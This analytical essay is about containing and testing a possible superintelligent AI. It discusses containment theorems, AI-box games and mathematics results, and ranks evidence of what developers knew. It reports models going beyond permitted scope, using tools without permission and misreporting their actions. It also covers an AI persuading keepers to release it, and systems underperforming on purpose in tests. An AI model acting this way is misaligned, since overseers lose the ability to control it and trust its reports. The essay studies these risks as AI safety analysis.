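Keeping a system from the public is a much weaker measure than boxing it, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned release of Astra, an update to its most advanced model. Internal tests had found the update better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. It could continue a task or use outside tools without permission. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, adds that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

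OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the product of the first and largest stage of training, in order to train it further. Withholding a release determines who may use a model, but not what the model can reach while staff train, test and use it. Companies do use models internally before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next pair of models, has a separate section on their use inside the company. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release played the main part in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт.

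OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. It scrapped that update to establish stronger safeguards and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, on 17 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra used the same base model, customers had much of the withheld system before the end of the year. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. This is containment in the sense used here, because it restricts what the models can reach, whoever is using them.

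The episode also shows that one version's good behaviour does not guarantee the next version's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the original model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in ordinary use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A few weeks later OpenAI withheld the update, partly because the updated model did not reliably stay within its scope. The company may have used different tests in the two cases, so the results do not measure a decline. Still, keepers who rely on good behaviour have to establish it again for every new version, and in story B they improve the system for years.

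### The containment theorem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that containment is impossible in principle. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program, R, that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm-checker that can correctly determine, in a limited time, whether running any given program on any given input would harm people.

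Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "it halts" and halting if the answer is "it runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such procedure can exist.

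Now suppose that someone has a perfect harm-checker. Take any program T and its input I, and build a longer program that does two things in order:

1. Run T on I.
2. If T finishes, run a routine that harms people.

Alfonseca and colleagues call the longer program HaltHarm. They treat T as isolated from the world, so running it harms nobody, and HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts. Anyone with a perfect harm-checker could therefore find out whether T halts by checking HaltHarm. Since T could be any program, this would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible, so no perfect harm-checker can exist.

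For example, let T check 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. A harm-checker that could judge the corresponding HaltHarm program would settle the question. A perfect checker would have to settle every problem that can be written as a search.

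The proof is valid, but it shows only that no single procedure can judge all programs correctly. Any proposed checker will misjudge some program or never finish judging it, but the machine in the keepers' facility need not be that program. For one program and one input, the right answer is either yes or no, so a trivial procedure that always prints that answer would be correct. The keepers may not know which answer is right, but Turing's result is not what prevents them from knowing.

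Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program and that the world can supply it with any input, since both are arbitrarily complex. If so, no procedure could judge even this one machine in every possible state of the world. But its keepers only have to deal with the states that arise, and they control much of the input a boxed machine receives.

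Alfonseca and colleagues also compare judging a superintelligence to a puzzle about very small machines. A "busy beaver" is the machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts, and no general procedure can decide whether a machine is one. When they wrote, the puzzle was unsolved even for machines with five working states, because about 40 of them behaved too irregularly for anyone to prove that they never halted. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that judging a superintelligence would be harder still. In 2024, an online collaboration completed a proof for all the five-state machines by working through the difficult ones individually, though the general problem remains unsolvable. Six-state machines are still far out of reach, so the comparison supports the view that judging a superintelligence would be extremely hard, but not that it would be impossible.

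The definition of "containable" is also strict, because a control strategy must stop every harmful action and permit all others. A strategy that permits nothing prevents all harm but fails the definition. A strategy that permits only what it can prove harmless also fails, because it will sometimes refuse a safe action. Engineers already prove properties of restricted kinds of program, including software that schedules trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such methods are useless for a machine that takes in the whole state of the world and works on epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may well be right, but in that case the obstacle to containment is the work people want the machine to do.

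The proof depends on isolation. The step in which T runs without harming anyone works only because T cannot affect the outside world, which is what a sealed box is supposed to ensure. Keepers of an isolated machine need to know that its computations cannot reach anything outside, which depends on walls, cables and power supplies, but they need not predict what it will compute. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss complete isolation, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and object that it would sacrifice the enormous benefits of superintelligence. Chalmers had already made much the same objection without relying on a theorem.

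People need prediction again when they act on the machine's answers. If an oracle proposes a new drug, somebody has to judge what it will do to patients, and the theorem shows that no method of judging such proposals could be right about all of them. The same is true of the methods people use on ordinary software, so the limit matters less than it may seem to. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without formal proof that they are safe, and feel confident for practical purposes. They doubt that this confidence should extend to a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory cannot settle the matter. They also apply their reasoning to whether any test could let people recognize a superintelligence.

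### The AI-box games

Containing an oracle also depends on the people who read its answers. In the 2000s Yudkowsky played a series of games to test whether an AI could get out through conversation alone. He played the AI, and another person played a keeper who could release it or refuse. By his own account, the keeper let him out in three of the five games. The players agreed not to publish their conversations.

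Five games would be weak evidence even if everything about them were public. Three successes out of five would fit any underlying success rate from about 15% to 95% if the games were a random sample, which they were not. The keepers had taken an interest in the challenge, and the same person played the AI each time. The keepers also knew that giving in would have no effect on the world. Because the conversations are not public, nobody else can check whether a real keeper would have found the arguments convincing.

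The games show, at most, that some people who expected to refuse to release the AI ended up releasing it. This is a reason to avoid a box that one person can open after a conversation with the AI. It isn't relevant to a sealed system, and is barely relevant to a system that can be released only if many people who never talk to it agree.

### How takeoff speed affects containment

A hard takeoff leaves the keepers with whatever restrictions they already have. Suppose they need six weeks to design, install and test a new one. Working on one at a time, they could add 26 during a three-year takeoff like the one in story B, and three during the last five months before superintelligence in *AI 2027*. They could not finish even one in the three days of story A.

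A system could still go through a hard takeoff inside a box and stay there, as in the boxed version of story A. But its developer would have needed a box strong enough to hold a superintelligence while the system was still at human level. The developer would have had to accept the full loss of usefulness from that containment when the system was about as dangerous as a capable employee and rivals were connecting similar systems to everything. A developer that waited for clear signs of danger before accepting that loss would be too late in a hard takeoff, though perhaps not in a slower one.

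A slower takeoff gives keepers time to tighten the restrictions, but also to relax them. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to all paying subscribers within days. Over three years, the keepers in story B would receive many requests to connect the system to one more tool or customer. Each month without an incident would make these requests look safer to grant, although such a month may be weak evidence that the containment works.

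## How tests could show that a contained system is superintelligent

By 2034 the keepers in story B have tested their system and accept that it is superintelligent. Under Bostrom's definition, their tests would have to show that it does much better than the best humans in virtually every domain of interest. A chess program does this only in chess, while an assistant that answers ordinary questions about everything may not do much better than the best humans at any of it.

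### Measuring margin and breadth

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) rates AI systems by performance and generality. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version, for one task or a well-defined group of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of mental tasks that includes learning new skills. The paper classes the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and puts the ChatGPT of 2023 on the lowest general level, "emerging". It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that is both superhuman and general.

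The scale measures breadth better than margin. A program that narrowly beats the world's best player and a program that beats her every time are both superhuman on it, although Bostrom requires a system to exceed the best humans greatly. Chess players measure the margin with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player should on average score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

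with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 800 points gives 99%. Few other fields have such a measure. Elsewhere the keepers would need a substitute, such as the share of problems that the system solves and the best experts do not.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-5 scored 57% in total and 0% for storing long-term memories. A score of 100% means human level, so the scale can't show that a system is superintelligent. The total can also hide a weak domain, and for superintelligence the weakest domains matter more than the average. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would still score 90%.

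Other recent definitions are less precise. An October 2025 public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence described it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition sets no threshold for the margin or for the range of tasks. A system could meet the RAND report's definition of general intelligence without outperforming the best person at anything. A bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed in the US Congress in 2026 lists precursors of superintelligence, including recursive self-improvement. Regulators could look for these without measuring how far a system outperforms humans.

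The word "virtually" in Bostrom's definition is useful in testing because it leaves room for a few failures. Suppose the keepers test 20 domains, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a superhuman system. If the errors are independent, a system that is superhuman in all 20 domains would pass every test only about 36% of the time. Keepers who required a perfect record would probably miss it, so they should allow a few failures and investigate each one.

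### Checking answers that nobody could find

People can recognize an ability greater than their own because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Someone looking for the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 could divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed at the 23rd prime, 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The gap grows with the size of the number. Nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to factor a 600-digit product of two large, well-chosen primes, but a laptop can multiply two such primes in a fraction of a second. If a boxed system produced the factors, its keepers would know that it had either found an unpublished method or got hold of the primes.

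Formal proofs extend this advantage to much of mathematics. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes out a statement and its proof in such detail that a program can check every step. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) explains that a "sorry" count of zero means that no step remains unproven. Ordinary written proofs are much harder to judge. OpenAI tried its models on ten research-level problems in February 2026, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

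A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The checker would accept a very short proof, since 4 = 1 + 3, 6 = 1 + 5 and so on, but the original problem would remain unsolved. A formal proof also doesn't show that the result is new or important.

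Formal proofs are particularly well suited to testing a contained system, because an ordinary program inside the facility could check each proof and report only whether it passed. Nobody would have to read anything the system wrote, so very little information from it would get out. The keepers would still have to trust the checking program, but they could run the proof through a second one written by different people.

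Predictions can show ability outside mathematics. Suppose the best human forecasters have a 70% chance of being right about each of 20 unrelated events. They would get all 20 right about once in 1,250 attempts, so a system that did it would probably know something they didn't. But if the keepers tested 1,000 systems that were only as good as those forecasters, there would be a 55% chance that at least one got a perfect score by luck. The events have to be unrelated because 20 forecasts of house prices, for example, could all come true for the same reason. The keepers could seal the predictions until the events had happened so that nobody could act on them.

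A working design can also be convincing evidence, because engineers can test it without understanding how the system thought of it. If a system designs a battery to store twice as much energy as any other, they can build it and measure the result. But the test only shows that the battery works under the conditions they tried. The battery could still catch fire after three years, and a computer chip could contain a circuit that no test has triggered. Somebody also has to follow the system's instructions to build the design, which gives the system more influence outside its containment than a formal proof does.

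### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

The loser of a game can know who won without understanding the winner's moves. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player would play at least as well as that player. A weaker player can't predict the moves but can still reasonably expect to lose, based on the record of earlier games.

Keepers could come to believe in a system's superiority in the same way. After it had solved hundreds of engineering problems better than the best engineers, they would expect it to solve the next one better too, even with no idea what the solution would look like. They could be proved wrong, because the system might fail. For the same reason, they would have cause to worry about their box, since their own failure to think of a way out is little evidence that a much better strategist couldn't find one.

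A record of wins is evidence only about the game played and the opponents faced. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that was better than the best humans at ordinary play. He used a tactic that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses, and that ordinary opponents had never found. Keepers who want to show that a system's ability is broad therefore need opponents who search for weaknesses, as well as opponents who play well.

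### What a box makes hard to test

Some abilities are hard to test without letting the system affect the outside world.

| Domain | How people find out whether the answer is good | What has to leave the box |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program checks a formal proof | A yes or no |
| Programming | Other programs test the code | A list of passes and failures |
| Forecasting | The events happen or do not | Predictions, after the events |
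| Laboratory science | Researchers run experiments | Instructions that people follow |
| Strategy | Events unfold over months or years | Advice that people act on |
| Persuasion | Someone changes their mind or behaviour | Arguments aimed at people |

Tests in laboratory science can go only as fast as the natural processes they measure. If a system proposes a cancer drug and the measure of success is how many patients are alive after five years, the test takes at least five years, however quickly the system came up with the drug. Simulations are faster, but they contain only science that people already know, and the test is meant to find out whether the system knows more.

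Strategic skill is even harder to test, because a government that followed the system's advice and prospered could not rerun the decade without that advice to see whether it would have done as well. War games can be repeated, but people write their rules and judge the outcomes, so a system might win by exploiting a mistake in the rules. It might also lose with a plan that would have worked in a real war.

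A system passes a persuasion test by getting a person to do what it asks. To limit the risk, the keepers could use volunteers who have no power over the box and have the system ask for something harmless, such as a donation to charity. But this would measure how well the system persuades strangers to give money, which may differ from how well it could persuade a tired operator to connect a cable. Making the test more realistic would also bring it closer to an actual escape attempt.

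Keepers of a strict box might therefore know for years that their system was superhuman at mathematics, programming and games, but only guess at its skill in strategy and persuasion, which are among the abilities it would most need to escape. They should be careful about extrapolating from the skills they can test to those they can't, because the system is likely to be furthest ahead where its work is easiest to check.

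### The argument from Rice's theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues, whose containment theorem concerns harm, also argue that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. According to the theorem, if some programs have a given behavioral property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program, in a finite time, whether it has that property. One of their examples is accepting exactly one input, as a password checker should, and they count displaying superintelligence as another.

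The proof that no program can perfectly detect superintelligence follows the proof of the containment theorem, but replaces the routine that harms people with a superintelligent program. The combined program would display superintelligence only if its first part finished running, so a perfect detector would solve the halting problem.

This rules out a detector that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent a particular system from demonstrating its ability. Whether a program can play legal chess is also a non-trivial property, so no procedure can detect it in every program. People still know that Stockfish plays better than any grandmaster, because they have watched it play.

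Tests with a time limit avoid the theorem. If the keepers give the system 1,000 problems and stop it after an hour on each, they will have a score after at most 1,000 hours. Without a time limit, a system that eventually solves all the problems will still prove its ability, but the keepers may wait forever for one that never answers, since they can't be sure that it won't answer a minute later. Computability theory therefore allows people to recognize a superintelligence that shows what it can do, but rules out a general method of proving that a program will never do so.

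Alfonseca and colleagues are right that people may fail to notice a superintelligence, though for more ordinary reasons than the ones they give. Any test contains a finite number of questions, so it can't prove that a system is superior in virtually every domain. But people also rely on limited evidence when they judge that someone is a good doctor, and they could judge a machine in the same way.

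### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI attempted to demonstrate superhuman ability on 6 October 2026 by publishing 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

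The best-known claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. If the conjecture is true, it is hard to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems that are slightly better than those current methods give. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports that this proof has a Lean certificate, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, but she found the manuscript impossible to read without help from an AI.

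OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised 14 others. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release said that its participation did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute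 de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

Mathematicians may not soon be able to tell whether the unformalised papers are correct by reading them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The writer also asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about one prominent result, and it answered that the result was a serious hallucination. This answer is weak evidence against the result, since the weaker model may have failed to follow the proof.

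A formal proof may not match the written proof it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its agents took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the formal proof did not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the formal proof, written in Lean, does solve the problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two proofs. If so, the formal proof verifies the theorem but not the written argument that people would read to understand it.

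People can check a proof they don't understand. On 26 October, for example, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* objected that the press release did not specify exactly what "existence" meant. Five external physicists then compared the formal statement with the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. A computer had checked about a million lines of Lean code, so the physicists could concentrate on whether the code addressed the right problem. The proof covers only half of the prize problem, and the other half, the mass gap, remains open.

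OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles much faster than exhaustive search as the puzzles grow. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI published a formal proof, and that a group including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to verify and explain it. If the proof holds, it will refute a hypothesis that most of their field thought was true.

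### What the manuscripts show about mathematics

The withdrawn papers barely weaken the case that the model is superhuman at proving theorems. Even if every result without full verification is wrong, roughly 186 families of results would remain, assuming the company's "about half" refers to families. No mathematician has settled long-open problems in so many fields within a few months. Even a few dozen correct solutions to problems as prominent as the Unique Games Conjecture would be strong evidence that the model is better than the best individual mathematicians at proving or disproving statements that people give it.

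The size of the margin varies from problem to problem. Aaronson writes that many of his colleagues had been closing in on one of the quantum computing results. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone on Unique Games while rumours of an AI proof circulated. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that ten people like Tadeusz Balaban, whose techniques the proof builds on, could have solved the problem by the 1990s. In these cases the model may have needed no idea beyond human reach, but doing the work of ten leading specialists still puts it far ahead of any one of them. Other results were more surprising. One manuscript solves a problem that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts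 expected.

The number of failures also matters. The 372 families are about 9% of the 4,000 problems, but this is only a rough success rate, because a family may cover several problems and OpenAI left out results that it thought less significant. When OpenAI published ten results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many problems it had spent money on without success. The October figure provides much the same information for the later release. A valid proof also need not be original. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

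Besides proving given statements, mathematicians choose which problems deserve attention, build theories and explain their arguments so that others can use them. Buzzard's low count of relevant manuscripts and Moshkovitz's trouble with the Unique Games paper suggest that the model was much weaker at some of these other tasks. The evidence is therefore stronger for superhuman theorem-proving than for superhuman mathematics as a whole.

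A general superintelligence would need far more. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) notes that mathematics attracts AI researchers partly because its problems are a proxy for a wide range of reasoning and planning tasks. A system that solves hard mathematical problems can probably reason well about some other things. But the proxy is much less reliable for machines than for people. A pocket calculator, for example, is better than people at arithmetic but can't reason about anything else. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. A lead in one field therefore does not guarantee a lead in another, even when the fields are similar in that computers can check much of the work. The manuscripts contain no tests of law, persuasion or military strategy.

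### Benchmarks and long research tasks

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems with known answers, shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. A model can't show a margin on a test where it gets nearly everything right. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave its model more open problems because its existing benchmarks were no longer difficult enough.

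Open problems have a different weakness, which is that a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of Erdős's problems online, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. This was useful, but it was evidence of skill at searching the literature, not at mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* notes that the disproof has already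 led to further work, which a rediscovered paper would have been less likely to do.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI score in March 2026 was about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports that on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that includes OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The difference came from the harness, which is the software that presents the games to the model and keeps track of what has happened. The foundation uses its standard harness to compare models from different companies.

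The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies, but the 99.9% score matters more to keepers who want to know what their system could do, because an escaped system would use whatever tools helped it. Neither score shows an advantage over people, who can solve every game, and the foundation does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

AI systems have had more mixed results on long research tasks. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished research papers. The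 agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general failure rate, and newer models may do better, but these cases show that an agent can complete every step of a project without reaching a conclusion that experts accept.

### Errors in both directions

A system can look better on a test than it is if the answers were in its training data, as GPT-5 nearly did in the Erdős episode. Keepers can reduce this risk by writing new problems after training ends and storing the answers where the system can't reach them. They also need to count every attempt, since a few impressive successes mean less if the system also failed thousands of times.

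Mistakes in a test could give a superintelligence a mediocre score. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a system loses a mark for being right. This becomes more likely as a system overtakes the people who write its tests, so keepers should have somebody re-examine each problem where the system disagrees with the official answer.

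Weak elicitation can also make a capable system look ordinary. Elicitation means getting a system to show everything it can do in a test, which includes giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough time. Allowing repeated attempts can matter just as much. A system with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If a program can check the answers, the keepers can discard the failures and use the system to solve such problems reliably. This doesn't work for strategy or persuasion, where nobody can tell in advance which of 100 plans or speeches is the good one.

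A system may also underperform on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. If a system scores 60% on a sound test in one set-up and 95% in another, its keepers should assume that it can score at least 95% and keep looking for a set-up in which it does better.

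## What would prove that its developers knew

In story B the developers accept in 2034 that their system is superintelligent, and it escapes in 2036. An investigator who arrives after the escape could probably tell from the system's actions that it was superintelligent. It would be harder to find out what the developers had believed two years earlier, and on what grounds.

Developers knew they were containing a superintelligence if the system was one, they had good evidence that it was, and they accepted that evidence before the escape. If they lacked the evidence or didn't accept it, the escape belongs in a different row of this table.

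| Situation | What the keepers had | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Good evidence | The system is superintelligent |
| Suspected | Some evidence, but too little to settle the matter | It may be |
| Missed or denied | Good evidence | It is not, or nobody asked |
| No evidence | Nothing that pointed to superintelligence | Nothing, or a guess |

A correct guess is not knowledge. Suppose an engineer calls each new version of the system superintelligent, and is wrong about the first nine but right about the tenth. He still did not know that the tenth was superintelligent, because he would have said so whatever it could do.

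A denial does not show whether the developers knew. If the directors tell a parliament that the system is ordinary, they knew otherwise if they privately accepted the test results, but not if they read the results and honestly rejected them, even for poor reasons.

An investigator might still find that the developers should have known. This can be true even if nobody at the company ever drew the conclusion, because it depends on what careful people in the same position would have concluded. The investigator wouldn't need evidence of what the developers believed, as they would to prove that the developers knew. It is enough to show which tests the developers ran, or could easily have run, and what a competent reader would have concluded from the results. The mistake is also different, since these developers misjudged what the machine was, rather than making a bad decision about something they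 knew to be a superintelligence.

Some developers might avoid a test because they fear the result. Courts in several countries treat such deliberate avoidance as equivalent to knowledge, so that people can't escape blame by choosing not to find out. That is a sensible rule for assigning blame, but it doesn't help establish when the developers knew. If they cancelled the decisive test in 2034, they would only have suspected that the system was a superintelligence, and they would have planned its containment on that basis.

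### Whose knowledge counts

A company's thousands of employees do not all learn things on the same day. Suppose that in story B the evidence spreads from the laboratory and the system escapes in March 2036.

| Who accepts the evidence | When | Known containment before the escape |
|---|---|---|
| The research team | February 2034 | 25 months |
| The company's leadership | June 2034 | 21 months |
| An outside evaluator | January 2035 | 14 months |
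| The government | September 2035 | 6 months |
| The public | After the escape | None |

The events are the same in every row, but the answer ranges from more than two years to nothing, so anyone who claims that "they knew" needs to specify who knew. The leadership's row is the most useful for judging how the keepers ran the containment, because the leaders can pay for new guards or switch the system off. The government's row, and perhaps the public's, matters more for judging whether a country knowingly accepted the risk.

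Staff can also know of a danger that their organisation's senior decision-makers never hear about. On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the presidential commission on the disaster found that the NASA officials who made the final decision had not heard of the objection. An investigator who asked only whether "the shuttle programme" had received a warning would find that it had, but would miss the most important failure.

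People outside a company may not know that a system exists. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has not publicly named the unreleased model behind much of the Hugging Face attack and has since deactivated it. The public had no way of knowing what OpenAI's researchers knew about that model's abilities before July.

### Ranking the evidence

After an escape, six kinds of evidence could help settle whether the developers knew. They are ranked below by how much each would help.

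| Rank | Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A formal finding from before the escape, with its tests attached | That the company had good grounds and accepted them | The company writes it, and can put it off |
| 2 | Dated test results | How good the grounds were | Perhaps nobody read or believed them |
| 3 | An outside evaluator's report | That someone with less at stake saw the evidence | The evaluator may have had little time or access |
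| 4 | Security measures raised because of the finding | That the leaders took it seriously enough to pay for them | A suspicion can justify the same measures |
| 5 | Internal messages | What particular people thought | People joke, boast and write in fragments |
| 6 | Later recollection | Where to look for better evidence | Hindsight and self-interest |

Test results would rank first as evidence that the keepers should have known, because it doesn't matter for that question whether the keepers accepted them. The ranking can also change with the content of the evidence. If the formal finding is that the system is ordinary, but two directors wrote to each other that week that it clearly isn't, their messages are better evidence of what they believed than the document they signed.

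Security measures are weaker evidence than they look, because it's often worth guarding against something unlikely. If new controls cost $10 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss, they are worth buying whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.1%. If the keepers tripled the number of guards in 2034, that shows they thought the system might be superintelligent. To show that they believed it was, the order for the guards would have to cite the finding that it was superintelligent.

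Every item except recollection depends on its date, and a company that controls its own files could alter them after an escape. It could protect itself from this suspicion, without revealing any secrets, by publishing a hash of each report when the report is written. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document, and changing a single comma in the document produces a completely different string. If the company publishes the hash in 2034 and the report in 2036, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the report existed, word for word, in 2034. The company could still publish hashes of two contradictory reports and later reveal only the convenient one, so it would have to number its reports and account for all of them.

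Recollection comes last because learning how something turned out changes what people remember having expected. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Some time after the visits, they asked the same people to recall the probabilities they had given. Although the participants had no reason to lie, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened.

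After an escape, there might be no record of what the developers had believed. An employee who thought in 2034 that there was a 20% chance the system was superintelligent might sincerely remember having been almost sure. Self-interest would distort memories further. A director facing trial would prefer to have known nothing, while an engineer with a book contract would want to have predicted the escape. Even if ten employees' memories agreed, they wouldn't be independent evidence, because all ten would know about the escape and would probably have discussed it.

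### The finding on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 produced an unusually complete public record of a company coming to accept that a system had a dangerous ability, in this case computer hacking. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

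| Date (2026) | What OpenAI stated about Astra | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out the Critical level | Suspected |
| 18 August | Preliminary evidence that Astra may meet it | Suspected |
| 1 September | Astra meets it | Known |
| 3 September | The rollout begins | Known |

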